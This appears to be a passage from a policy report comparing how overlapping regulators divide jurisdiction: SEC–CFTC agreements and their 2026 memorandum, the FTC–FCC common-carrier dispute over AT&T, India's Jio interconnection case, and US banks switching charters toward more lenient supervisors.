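The government included a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out its plans for new laws. Its summary of the bill mentioned quicker market reviews and the transfer of remedies. In *Pushing ahead*, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright expected the bill to follow the January proposals closely, including those the summary left out. Keir Starmer's government, which ran the consultation, has since ended. At the end of October, the Department for Business and Trade was still analysing the consultation responses, and the bill does not appear to have reached Parliament.

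## What can a memorandum of understanding settle between regulators?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures markets. Unlike British regulators in competition cases, they have no legally binding rules for deciding which of them takes a case. For more than forty years they have tried to manage the border between their jurisdictions partly by agreement. They could agree on how to treat each other but could not change the powers Congress had given them, and their worst disputes were about those powers.

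### Why a product can be both a security and a future

In *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1989), Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, described a security as, roughly, a stake in a common venture whose value is uncertain. A company share is the usual example. A future is a standard contract to buy or sell something on a fixed date, such as 1,000 gallons of orange juice at $1 a gallon. If juice costs $1.50 a gallon on that date, the seller usually pays the buyer the $500 difference rather than delivering the juice.

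Companies issue securities to raise money, whereas a juice company might buy futures to hedge against rising prices. When Congress created the CFTC in 1974, it thought of the agency as the regulator of hedging.

Options do not fit this division. An option to buy a share gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy the share later at a price fixed now. The company that issued the share gets no money from the deal, yet the option's value depends on the share, which is a security.

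Traders can also combine options to imitate a future. Suppose a trader buys an option to buy a share at $100, and sells someone else an option to make the trader buy the same share at $100. If the share ends at $120, the trader uses the first option and gains $20. If it ends at $80, the other person uses the second option and the trader loses $20. Apart from the cost of the options, a future at $100 would give the same results.

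Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over futures but did not define a future precisely. When the CFTC and the SEC disputed a new product, the winner therefore usually became its only regulator. Stock exchanges and futures exchanges also had money at stake because they wanted to sell the same products. Each agency sided with the exchanges it regulated, as Easterbrook wrote in *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. SEC* (1999).

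### The accord of 1981

In 1980 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) both claimed authority over options on certificates that passed on payments from home loans. The SEC let stock exchanges trade these options, and the futures exchanges challenged the decision in court. While the case was pending, the two chairmen, John Shad of the SEC and Philip Johnson of the CFTC, reached the Shad–Johnson accord. The SEC would regulate options on securities, and the CFTC would regulate futures on broad stock indexes.

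In 1982 the appeals court ruled, despite the accord, that the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction kept the stock exchanges out of this market. Congress then changed the law along much the same lines as the accord. It also added tie-breaking rules that gave the CFTC any product that was both a security and a future, and gave the SEC any product that was both a future and an option on a security.

The compromise left futures on a single company's shares with no legal market, although exchanges could offer options on those shares. Easterbrook noted that nobody had suggested an economic reason for the distinction. As the example above shows, a trader could build something very like the banned product from two legal ones, though with more transactions.

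Congress also required both agencies to approve each new stock-index future, which gave each a veto. Easterbrook remarked that if courts deferred to both agencies, the "stingier" one would prevail. A second veto catches more bad products, as Landau's argument for backup systems suggests, but it also blocks more harmless ones. If each agency wrongly rejects 10 per cent of harmless products, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 19 per cent.

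In 1984 the SEC and the CFTC issued a joint policy statement on which index futures they considered suitable. Among other things, an index had to include at least 25 American companies. The statement had no legal force, but futures exchanges followed it for many years. In 1997 Dow Jones agreed to license its stock indexes for futures trading, and the exchanges applied to trade futures on two of them, which had only 15 and 20 companies. The SEC had promptly let stock exchanges sell options on both indexes, but it refused to allow the futures. The CFTC disagreed with the refusal.

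In 1999 the court rejected the SEC's reasoning. The law required an index to reflect a substantial part of the market but did not require it to contain that part, and both indexes tracked their industries closely. The policy statement had lasted until the exchanges could gain a valuable product by challenging it.

Congress lifted the ban on single-stock futures in 2000 and made the SEC and the CFTC share oversight of them. The market remained small, and OneChicago, the main American exchange for these futures, closed in 2020. Few traders may have wanted them, or the ban and the shared oversight may have held the market back. Some interest remains, since the futures exchange CME has applied for an exemption to trade them, according to Traders Union's *SEC outlines SEC-CFTC harmonization agenda for trading, tokenized securities and 23-by-5 markets*.

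### Index participations

In February 1988 the Philadelphia Stock Exchange asked the SEC for permission to trade "index participations", and two other stock exchanges followed. A buyer paid for the contract up front, received payments matching the dividends on a group of shares, and could later exchange the contract for the current value of those shares. To the buyer, the contract resembled a share in an investment fund.

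The contract looked different to the seller, who did not have to own any of the shares. The seller had to deposit 150 per cent of the contract's value and would lose money if the shares rose, much as with a future.

The SEC concluded that index participations were securities and approved them in April 1989, and trading began in May. The futures exchanges sued, with the CFTC's support, and in August a court decided that the contracts were futures. The stock exchanges that had designed the product could no longer sell it, and the futures exchanges, which could apply to sell it, had little reason to promote it after suing to stop it.

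In *Statement on the Commission’s Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), Paul Atkins, the SEC's current chairman, blames "turf wars" between the two agencies for a "void of unrealized financial products". He was announcing a new product, so he had reason to stress the contrast. Single-stock futures and index participations support his complaint, but nobody can count the products that exchanges never proposed, and some of those might have harmed investors.

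### The memorandum of March 2026

The border became more complicated in 2010, when Congress divided the regulation of swaps. In a swap, two parties agree to make payments that depend on something such as an interest rate, a share price or an event. The CFTC regulates most swaps. The SEC regulates those tied to a single security, a narrow group of securities, or an event that directly affects one company's finances. Both agencies regulate some swaps, known as "mixed swaps."

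In 2025 the SEC and the CFTC acknowledged that their different laws had produced both gaps and duplication (Dodd Frank Update, *SEC, CFTC outline plan to harmonize regulatory approaches to novel assets*, 2025). Atkins and Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, signed a new memorandum on 11 March 2026 to replace one from 2018. The SEC's *Memorandum of Understanding* contains four main procedures.

| Subject | What the agencies plan to do | Main qualification |
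|---|---|---|
| Early notice | Tell each other in advance about planned rules, proposals for new products, and enforcement that could harm a firm or market they share | Only where practicable and appropriate |
| Examinations | Plan inspections together and share findings on firms registered with both | They will "strive" to do so, and need only consider a coordinated inspection |
| Investigations | Identify possible overlap at the start, then discuss charges, penalties and timing | Each agency can still bring its own case |
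| Data | Share data on request, and arrange direct access to each other's swap records | Each agency decides whether to share |

Suppose a firm that trades both shares and futures for its customers cannot account for some of their money. If the SEC opened an investigation, its staff would try to tell the CFTC at the start. The agencies could then coordinate interviews and document requests, and confer before either sent a Wells notice, which warns a firm that staff intend to recommend charges. This could spare the firm duplicate work and reduce the risk of conflicting orders.

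Both agencies could sue, because the memorandum, unlike the British competition rules, does not determine which of them takes the case. The CFTC also cannot use it to force the SEC to hand over a document. The agencies agree in one article to share data on request, but an earlier article leaves all sharing to each agency's "sole discretion".

The memorandum creates no binding obligations and changes neither agency's powers, a reading shared by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026). If the agencies disagree about how to apply it, their chairmen or the chairmen's delegates must resolve the disagreement without an outside arbiter. Either agency can withdraw with 30 days' written notice.

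The memorandum may help most with confidentiality. An agency that receives confidential information can use it in its own investigations, but must normally tell the other agency first. It generally needs written consent to pass the information to anyone else, and these protections continue if the memorandum ends. Officials may be more willing to share evidence if they know what will happen to it. The agencies must still obey any law that restricts disclosure, so a memorandum could not remove barriers like those in Canada's competition and privacy laws.

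Early notice also eases the volunteer's dilemma, though as in Britain, each agency may still leave the work to the other.

### Results so far

The agencies issued a joint interpretation of how securities law applies to digital assets soon after signing the memorandum, according to *Harmonization* (2026), a post on a website for corporate lawyers. In June they asked for public comments on the definitions of swaps, the reporting of swap data, and the deposits that investors must provide when they trade in both agencies' markets. In mid-November the SEC's page on the joint initiative listed these three requests but no joint rule. The Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC and CFTC Agree to Align Regulatory Approaches* was right that the memorandum "falls far short of rulemaking", though eight months is a short time to write a joint rule.

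The results of joint inspections and early consultation are harder to judge because agencies do most of that work in private. A fair test would compare how often firms faced duplicate inspections before and after March 2026.

A new product shows how much remains unsettled. In October the SEC allowed the exchange company Cboe to list options that pay $1 if a company's reported results meet a set condition and nothing otherwise. The condition might be, for example, that the company reports more than a certain number of sales. Tupikova (2026) reported in *SEC Approves Cboe Binary Options on 23 Companies' KPIs* that the options cover 23 companies.

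This resembles an event contract, in which people bet on whether something will happen. The two agencies had asked what distinguishes event contracts from options like these in their June request in the Federal Register (2026). The SEC approved Cboe's options before the agencies adopted a joint rule on the question. Atkins said the approval applied only to those options, and that the CFTC could still have jurisdiction over contracts on the same company results in a different form.

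The decision let a new product go ahead without another court case, which suggests that relations have improved. But two nearly identical bets could still come under different regulators because of how an exchange wrote the contracts.

### When the law requires cooperation

Britain's two main financial regulators have less freedom to stop cooperating. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how those firms treat customers, so both regulators oversee a large bank.

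The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as amended in 2012, requires the FCA and PRA to coordinate their work. Each must consult the other before acting in a way that could seriously obstruct the other's objectives. They must also have a memorandum describing their roles, review it at least once a year and publish it, and the Treasury must put it before Parliament. The FCA and PRA therefore cannot choose to do without a memorandum, whereas the chairmen of the SEC and CFTC can end theirs with a letter.

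The duty to coordinate applies only as far as coordination is compatible with each regulator's objectives and the burden of doing so is proportionate to the benefits. A regulator could therefore consult properly and still go ahead over the other's objections.

Parliament let the PRA block the FCA in some of the most dangerous disagreements. Suppose the FCA plans to ban a bank from selling its main product because the bank has misled customers, and the PRA fears that the ban would make the bank collapse and set off a wider crisis. The PRA can order the FCA not to act if it believes the ban may threaten the stability of the British financial system, or cause the bank to fail in a way that would harm that system. It must also believe that the order is necessary to prevent this.

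The FCA has no matching power to stop the PRA from protecting a bank's finances, but the PRA needs the FCA's consent to authorise a new bank.

The PRA's veto could leave customers exposed to harm for longer, but Parliament accepted that risk when it decided in advance that financial stability would come first in these cases. A voluntary memorandum could state the same priority, but the FCA could abandon it during a crisis, when it was most needed.

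### What makes an agreement hold

Freeman and Rossi's survey of American agencies includes a stronger tool than a memorandum, the joint rule. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency, which was responsible for greenhouse gas emissions, and the Transportation Department's road safety agency, which was responsible for fuel economy, issued a joint rule on cars. Carmakers had to satisfy both agencies with the same engines, and they wanted a consistent national standard. The White House helped broker the policy.

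A joint rule binds companies, and agencies normally have to consult the public before they change it, so it is harder to abandon than a memorandum. It also takes longer to write, which makes it poorly suited to short-term matters such as scheduling next month's inspections.

The cooperation on cars had support from the White House and the industry, and both also matter to the 2026 memorandum. President Trump chose both chairmen, who want to make it easier to launch financial products, and firms registered with both agencies want fewer duplicate demands. But either agency could lose interest under a new chairman. The current chairmen's shared aims may also make both agencies more likely to miss the same risk, even if they cooperate well.

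A memorandum is quick to make and easy to correct, and it works best when the agencies already have the powers they need and mainly have to organise their work. They can use it to decide who inspects a firm first, whom to call about a new case and how to protect each other's confidential documents. They can also agree that one of them will normally handle a certain kind of case, as the two agencies with power over drug advertising did in 1954.

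Some disputes over definitions need a binding rule, but not always a new law. In 2010 Congress gave the SEC and CFTC joint authority to define swaps in more detail. The two agencies could therefore write a joint rule on which of them oversees which event contracts, as long as it stayed within the statute.

Legislation is necessary when an agency lacks a power or the law forbids the solution. The CFTC can pursue fraud in the direct buying and selling of a commodity, but it has no general power to supervise that trading as it does futures trading. This limits its oversight of digital assets such as bitcoin, and a memorandum with the SEC cannot create the missing power. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Clarity Act, which would have given the CFTC a much larger role.

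The Clarity Act failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September 2026 by a vote of 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The CFTC then sent its own proposed rules on digital assets to the White House for review (Law360, *CFTC Sends Crypto Rules To White House After Bill Stalls*). Through such rules the agency can make fuller use of its existing powers, but it cannot give itself powers that Congress has not granted.

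The same limit would apply to Company A's faulty model. Under a memorandum, the financial and water regulators could compare the odd loan refusals with the burst main and trace both to the same update, which might save weeks. But if neither regulator already had authority over Company A, the memorandum would not let them make it repair the model.

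## How does a gap open between two regulators that both have a remit?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices in most of the American economy. It may not act against "common carriers", such as phone companies, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates. Together, the two agencies should cover everything a phone company does, but in 2016 a court nearly put large parts of the industry outside the authority of both.

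A gap can open in three ways. A law may exempt a type of firm from one regulator without giving all of the firm's business to another. A change in a service's legal category may move it to a regulator that lacks suitable rules or powers. Or one authority may have to wait for another that is slow to decide. The first two have caused trouble in American broadband, and the third caused trouble in a dispute between phone companies in India.

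### Exempting a firm or exempting an activity

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, another agency already regulated railways and phone companies. To avoid conflict between the two agencies, Congress exempted "common carriers subject to the Acts to regulate commerce" from the FTC's powers. A common carrier is a business that carries goods, passengers or messages for the public. The FCC took over regulating phone companies in 1934.

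Lawyers have read the exemption in two ways. Under the status reading, a common carrier is exempt in everything it does, while under the activity reading it is exempt only when it acts as a carrier. The difference already mattered in 1914, when some carriers also ran amusement parks.

It mattered much more in October 2014, when the FTC (2014) sued AT&T Mobility over its "unlimited" data plans. According to the complaint, AT&T had since 2011 slowed the connections of unlimited-plan customers who used more than a set amount of data in a month, sometimes as little as 2 gigabytes. Speeds often fell by 80 to 90 per cent, which made maps and video almost unusable. AT&T had done this more than 25 million times, to at least 3.5 million customers, and it charged a termination fee to those who cancelled.

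AT&T asked the court to dismiss the case because the company was a common carrier. Mobile data was not a common-carrier service at the time, but phone calls were, and AT&T sold both. In August 2016, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, unanimously accepted the status reading. This meant the FTC could not sue AT&T over mobile data because AT&T also carried calls.

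Suppose a phone company also sells home security cameras and falsely advertises that nobody else can see the pictures. Under the activity reading, the FTC can sue because selling cameras is not common carriage. Under the status reading, the FTC cannot sue, and the FCC could do little because its powers over carriers cover only practices connected with communication services. State authorities might step in. The FTC could still sue a rival that sold only cameras and made the same false claim. The same would apply to an AI assistant sold by the phone company as to its cameras.

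The 2016 ruling might have reached well beyond traditional phone companies. By then the FCC had classified all public broadband as common carriage, as the law firm Proskauer's *Of Lunch Stands and Merry-Go-Rounds* (2016) pointed out, so cable companies could have claimed the exemption too. Some critics feared that even Google would escape the FTC, because its parent company, Alphabet, sold fibre broadband and mobile service. The think tank ITIF called such fears "way overblown" in *Ninth Circuit Throws Wrench Jurisdictional Boundary Between FCC and FTC* (2016). The judges had said that AT&T's status did not depend on a minor division with a tiny share of its revenue, which suggested that a small sideline would not exempt a whole company. But ITIF also thought it "entirely unclear" where the line would fall, so a company that earned a tenth of its revenue from broadband could not have known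 whether the FTC had any power over it.

### The full court's answer

In May 2017, Chief Judge Thomas ordered a rehearing of *FTC v. AT&T Mobility LLC*, which stopped courts in the circuit from treating the 2016 ruling as precedent. In February 2018, a panel of eleven judges adopted the activity reading.

In *FTC v. AT&T Mobility LLC*, Judge McKeown (2018) noted that the statute exempts banks outright but exempts carriers only if they are "subject to" the laws on carriers. Those laws covered a company only so far as it acted as a carrier, and courts before 1914 had understood the term "carrier" in the same way. The congressman who managed the bill in the House had also said the FTC should be able to investigate a railway's work outside its role as a carrier.

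AT&T had a reasonable argument from the same statute. In 1958 Congress changed the exemption for meatpackers so that it applied only "insofar as" they were subject to the law on meatpacking. Congress evidently knew how to limit an exemption to certain activities, but it had not used those words for carriers. McKeown replied that a small wording change in 1958 revealed little about what Congress meant in 1914.

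Both agencies supported the activity reading. The FCC had exclusive power over carriers, but it argued that the FTC should keep jurisdiction over the rest of their business. Its brief warned that the status reading could open "a potentially substantial regulatory gap". The SEC and the CFTC, by contrast, had spent years fighting over which of them should regulate new products. The court gave the FCC and FTC's shared view some weight, though it did not have to follow it.

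AT&T settled in November 2019 and paid $60 million for refunds, or about $17 for each of the 3.5 million customers, the FTC announced. The company also had to prominently disclose any limits on the speed of its data plans. The dispute over which agency had jurisdiction took up more than three of the five years between the complaint and the settlement.

### When a service changes category

Even under the activity reading, the FTC's power depends on how the law classifies the activity. Since 1996 the Communications Act has distinguished telecommunications services, which transmit information of the customer's choosing without changing it, from information services, which let customers store, retrieve or process information. Only telecommunications services are common carriage.

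For almost twenty years the FCC treated broadband as an information service, which left it under the FTC's jurisdiction. In March 2015 the FCC reclassified it as a telecommunications service to impose net neutrality rules, which stop broadband providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. As a side effect, the FTC lost its power over broadband service.

AT&T argued that the change also ended the case about its unlimited plans, but the court disagreed because the FCC's order applied only to the future. Applying it to the past would have left customers much worse off, because the FCC cannot seek refunds for consumers and can penalise only conduct from the previous year, whereas the slowdowns had begun in 2011. When a service moves to a new regulator, the old one therefore needs to keep its power over earlier conduct, especially if the new one has weaker remedies.

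The two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding in November 2015. They agreed that the FTC could still act on a carrier's other activities, and that FTC enforcement would not limit the FCC's own powers. McKeown later called this "a classic example of concurrent jurisdiction". But the memorandum only recorded the agencies' reading of the law, and nine months later the three judges read the exemption as covering a carrier's other activities too.

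In 2016 the FCC wrote privacy rules for broadband providers. In April 2017 Congress overturned them under the Congressional Review Act, which also bars an agency from later issuing a rule that is "substantially the same". The FCC returned to its 2007 rules, which focused on records of how customers used their phone service, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC* (2025).

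Broadband was still common carriage in the summer of 2017, so the FTC could not have acted against a provider that sold its customers' browsing histories. The FCC no longer had detailed rules against such sales. The gap was partial, because the FCC could still have tried to bring a case under the general duties in the Communications Act, but it would have had to do so shortly after Congress rejected its attempt to spell out what those duties meant for broadband.

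In December 2017 the FCC voted to make broadband an information service again and return oversight of it to the FTC. The agencies signed a second memorandum that month. The FCC would check whether providers had published the required information about their service, and the FTC would act if that information was false or a provider treated customers unfairly.

This was a sensible division of work, but the full Ninth Circuit had not yet decided the AT&T case. If it had kept the status reading, the FCC would have handed oversight of broadband to an agency with no power over AT&T or any other broadband provider that also sold phone service. The court ruled for the FTC two months later, so the plan worked, partly by luck.

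The FCC reversed itself again in 2024 and reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order that August and set it aside in January 2025. Earlier courts had upheld both the 2015 and the 2018 classifications because they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court had since ended that practice, so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the statute itself and held in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) that broadband providers offer only an information service. It expected the ruling to end the FCC's "vacillations".

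The ruling makes another accidental transfer less likely, since the FCC can no longer move broadband between regulators by changing its reading of the law. It also makes a mistake harder to correct, because the FCC would probably need a new law to take broadband back. Settling the category of one service does not help with new products that fit no category, as happened with some AI chatbots under British online safety law.

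### Who is responsible now

The 2018 and 2025 rulings together give the FTC responsibility for unfair and deceptive practices in broadband. The FCC still regulates phone calls, but it generally has no direct role in regulating home or mobile broadband unless Congress gives it one, as Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) explains. The table compares this with the outcome if the 2016 ruling had survived.

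| What a phone company does | Federal agency that can act now | If the status reading had survived |
|---|---|---|
| Charges unreasonable prices for calls | FCC | FCC |
| Secretly slows "unlimited" mobile data | FTC | Perhaps neither |
| Makes false claims about its home cameras | FTC | Neither |

The 2018 ruling binds only courts in the western states. Other appeals courts have mostly understood common carriage the same way, although McKeown acknowledged that the Seventh Circuit had once hinted at a different view.

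The FTC's responsibility for broadband also does not replace the rules that the FCC lost. If a provider promises to treat all websites equally and then slows one, the FTC can sue it for deception. If the provider announces that it will slow the website, the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, which is harder. Some states' own net neutrality laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*.

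A possible gap remains in phone service itself, where the FTC has no authority even under the activity reading. In 2024 the FCC published a rule requiring phone companies to report leaks of personal information such as Social Security numbers. Industry groups challenged it, arguing that the FCC lacked the power to issue it and that it repeated part of a rule Congress had struck down in 2017. In August 2025 a Sixth Circuit panel upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority relied mainly on the FCC's power over "unjust or unreasonable" practices, but added that reading this power more narrowly would leave phone customers in a "regulatory gap", because the FTC could not protect them.

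The full court vacated that decision in July 2026 and agreed to rehear the case, with argument set for 21 October, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *In WLF Victory, Sixth Circuit Agrees to Reconsider Case* (2026), a statement from a group that supports the challengers. The FCC was still considering that month whether to reverse the rule (Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Data Breach Rules Still Under Review, Agency Says* (2026)). If the court decides that the FCC lacks the power, a Social Security number could have less federal protection at a phone company than at a retailer.

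### Waiting for another authority

In *Competition Commission of India v. Bharti Airtel* (2018), by contrast, two regulators had valid claims to the same dispute, and India's Supreme Court had to decide which should go first.

Reliance Jio launched a mobile network in September 2016. Its customers could call people on other networks only through points of interconnection, where one company's network hands calls to another's. Jio complained to the telecoms regulator that three established companies, Airtel, Vodafone and Idea, had provided too few of these points, causing many calls to fail. The Competition Commission of India received complaints that the three had agreed to hold Jio back. It ordered an investigation in April 2017, but the Bombay High Court quashed the order that September.

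In December 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the High Court's decision. It ruled that the telecoms regulator first had to decide the technical questions, such as how many links the companies owed Jio and whether they had provided them too slowly. The Competition Commission could investigate only after that, and only if the regulator's findings pointed to anti-competitive conduct. The court rejected the companies' argument that telecoms law excluded the Commission altogether, so the two authorities still had concurrent jurisdiction.

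Having the telecoms regulator decide first prevents contradictory decisions. Suppose telecoms rules gave an established company 90 days to provide a link, and each of the three companies took 80. The Competition Commission might treat the delay as evidence of a plot to obstruct Jio, while the telecoms regulator found that all three had met their obligations. Deciding in this order also lets the authority that understands networks settle how they work, so the companies don't have to argue the same technical point twice.

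However, companies can meet a technical obligation and still form a cartel. If the three companies had secretly agreed to take 80 days each, the agreement could harm competition even though each delay was within the rules. A competition authority that must wait for the telecoms regulator to find signs of wrongdoing may never get to investigate. Even if it does, messages may be gone by then and witnesses may have forgotten what they said.

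The wait can be long. The telecoms regulator recommended penalties of about 30 billion rupees against the three companies in October 2016. The government had not acted on the recommendation when the Supreme Court ruled more than two years later, and it did not demand the money until 2021. The Supreme Court set no deadline after which the Competition Commission could go ahead alone.

A rule like India's would do less harm if the technical stage had a deadline, or if the second authority could collect and preserve evidence during that stage. The CMA faces such a deadline when British regulators cannot agree which of them should take a case.

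A sequencing rule also needs an obvious authority to go first. India had such an authority for phone networks, but none of the regulators involved in Company A's faulty update has a special claim to decide what went wrong inside the model. If each had to wait for another's technical finding, they could wait indefinitely.

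## Do firms choose the more lenient regulator?

A bank in the United States can change its regulator by changing its charter, its licence to operate. Some banks have done this to escape a strict regulator, and banks that switch tend to receive better ratings afterwards. But many banks switch for other reasons, and economists disagree about whether letting banks choose their regulator makes banking riskier.

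### Charters and fees

A commercial bank can get a national charter from the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) or a charter from a state. A state bank answers to its state's banking department and to one federal regulator. Until 2011, the federal Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) chartered thrifts, which were savings banks required to keep most of their assets in mortgage lending.

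| Charter | Main regulators | Who charged the bank for supervision |
|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | OCC |
| State bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System | State banking department and Federal Reserve | Usually the state |
| Other state bank | State banking department and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Usually the state |
| Federal thrift, until 2011 | OTS | OTS |

State banks are under concurrent jurisdiction, but a bank that switches between a national and a state charter replaces all its main regulators at once and does not need the old ones' permission. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) reports that the new regulator typically takes 15 to 30 days to approve the move.

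The fees give regulators a reason to keep banks happy. They fund almost all of the OCC's budget. When Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after a merger in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2 per cent of its budget. The bank's successor returned to a national charter after another merger in 2004, and New York's banking department lost 27 per cent of its revenue.

### Countrywide, Washington Mutual and AIG

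Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, converted its national bank to a thrift on 12 March 2007. The Office of Thrift Supervision took over regulation of the bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and of the parent company from the Federal Reserve. *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*, in National Mortgage News, reported that Countrywide said it wanted greater efficiency and a single primary regulator.

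The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis of 2007–08, gave a less flattering account. In that account, as summarised in *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), the OCC had begun to look harder at how Countrywide valued homes, and the Federal Reserve had expressed doubts about the company's "option ARMs", mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest due, so that the debt could grow. The OTS promised more flexible oversight of mortgage lending, according to the newspaper report *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008).

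The OTS also needed the business. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* noted that Citigroup had just moved $174 billion of assets out of two thrifts. Another possible attraction of a thrift charter, according to the article, was that the OTS had a firmer legal right than the OCC to override state laws. A lender could want that either to avoid following fifty sets of rules or to avoid the strictest ones.

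Countrywide did much of its risky lending before it changed regulators, while the OCC and the Federal Reserve still supervised it. It was in serious trouble within months of the change, and Bank of America agreed to buy it in January 2008. The case is good evidence that a firm may look for a gentler regulator, but it does little to show that the new regulator's leniency ruined the firm.

Washington Mutual is better evidence of the harm lenient supervision can do, although a change of regulator did not cause its failure. The OTS identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank and its subprime lender, Long Beach, between 2004 and 2008, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The bank repeatedly promised to correct them but did not, and the OTS took no enforcement action to force it to until the bank was losing billions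 of dollars. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history.

The FDIC also had authority over Washington Mutual because it insured the bank's deposits, which gave it a strong reason to examine the bank. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the OTS resisted the FDIC's examinations and at times impeded them. Having a second regulator was of limited use while the OTS could obstruct it.

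The OTS was the federal supervisor of AIG, an insurance group, because AIG owned a savings bank, though the bank was a small part of its business. Another part of AIG, run largely from London, had sold credit default swaps, contracts that promised to cover other firms' losses on investments such as mortgage securities. When those securities lost value, AIG could not meet its partners' demands for cash, and the government rescued it in September 2008 with an initial loan of $85 billion.

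The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that AIG had selected a weak regulator, and that the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) lacked the ability to supervise such a large and complex company. An agency set up to oversee mortgage lenders might have missed the danger in AIG's credit default swaps even if it had been strict. A stricter agency would also have had limited power over them, because Congress had exempted most such swaps from regulation in 2000.

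The commission's majority thought stricter regulation and supervision could have prevented the crisis. Dissenting members replied that the crisis had struck many countries, so American supervision could not explain it, according to an encyclopedia article on the *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*. Lenders outside the OTS's supervision also made bad loans. *Neglect and Inaction*, a report by the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, described national banks under the OCC moving aggressively into mortgages with little or no proof of income. The OCC (2010) disputed some estimates of its share of subprime lending, arguing that people often confused banks with affiliates that other authorities supervised.

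Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, and the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC took over its work the following year.

### Two examiners, one bank

It is hard to tell whether one regulator is stricter than another, because banks choose their regulators. If state banks receive better ratings than national banks, state examiners may be more lenient, or state banks may be safer.

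Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ratings of the same bank. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns examining many state banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller ones. The bank does not choose which examiner comes next. If its rating tends to worsen under federal examiners, the cause is most likely the examiners rather than the bank.

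Examiners rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5, the worst. A bad rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and lead to more frequent examinations. In data from 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 per cent. Federal examiners made 69 per cent of the downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal decisions.

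After federal examinations, banks also reported more overdue loans, lower profits and more capital to absorb losses. These changes were small, but they suggest that the stricter ratings led banks to acknowledge problems sooner than they otherwise might have.

State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their departments had less money and fewer skilled staff. The study found no support for the theory that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. States with a wider gap in leniency between the two sets of examiners had more bank failures, although a weak local economy could contribute to both. The gap was also related to which states banks chose to enter, so banks may take it into account.

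State supervisors disputed some of the study's data and questioned its authors' independence. Two of the four authors worked at Federal Reserve banks, according to the address on a formal reply from the state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), and the Federal Reserve was one of the regulators being compared. The study covers only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, because other banks are not in the rotation, and most of the banks it covers were small.

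Before the rotation began, state banks faced both federal and state supervision in every period. Having the regulators take turns spared banks duplicate examinations, but Agarwal and colleagues found that it was significantly more lenient than having the tougher regulator involved every time.

### Better ratings after a switch

*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) uses examinations from 1993 to 2012 to study banks that switched between national and state charters. National banks that kept their charters received a rating of 3 or worse in 11.8 per cent of examinations, compared with 6.3 per cent for those that had switched to a state charter in the past year. Among state banks, the figures were 13.0 per cent for those that kept their charters and 3.1 per cent for those that switched to a national charter.

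These differences could arise without favourable treatment, because regulators are supposed to turn away troubled banks, so the banks that manage to switch should be safer than average. To separate the two explanations, Rezende used the fees that regulators charge. Each regulator's fees depend partly on a bank's size but don't rise smoothly with it. New York's, for example, rise sharply at $50 million of assets. Two banks of almost the same size and quality can therefore have quite different incentives to switch. Rezende calculated what each bank would pay based on size alone, and used this to estimate how switching itself affected ratings.

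By this method, switching reduced the chance of a rating of 3 or worse to almost zero, from about 12 per cent for national banks and about 14 per cent for state banks. Such large effects need some caution because, as Rezende acknowledged, they depend heavily on the mathematical form of the model. The reduction was 4 to 9 percentage points in simpler estimates that did not use the fees.

Banks benefited whichever way they moved between regulators, so the results cannot come from one set of regulators being more lenient than the other. The results fit better with regulators being more lenient toward newcomers than toward similar banks they already supervise.

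If that is right, banks that switched should have failed more often than other banks with the same rating, and they did. Among banks with a rating of 1 at the end of 2006, those that had switched in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012 as those that had not. Among banks with a rating of 2, they were about 50 per cent more likely. Rezende did not conclude that switching caused the failures. The banks may already have been riskier in ways their ratings did not reflect.

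A new regulator can also be slow without meaning to be lenient. Silverton Bank moved from a state to a national charter in August 2007. The OCC's examiners had already noticed significant weaknesses but kept the bank's rating at 2. They did not carry out a full examination until June 2008, 17 months after the Federal Reserve's last one, although the limit for such a bank was 12 months. They then gave Silverton the worst rating, 5, and it failed in 2009.

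### Good reasons to switch

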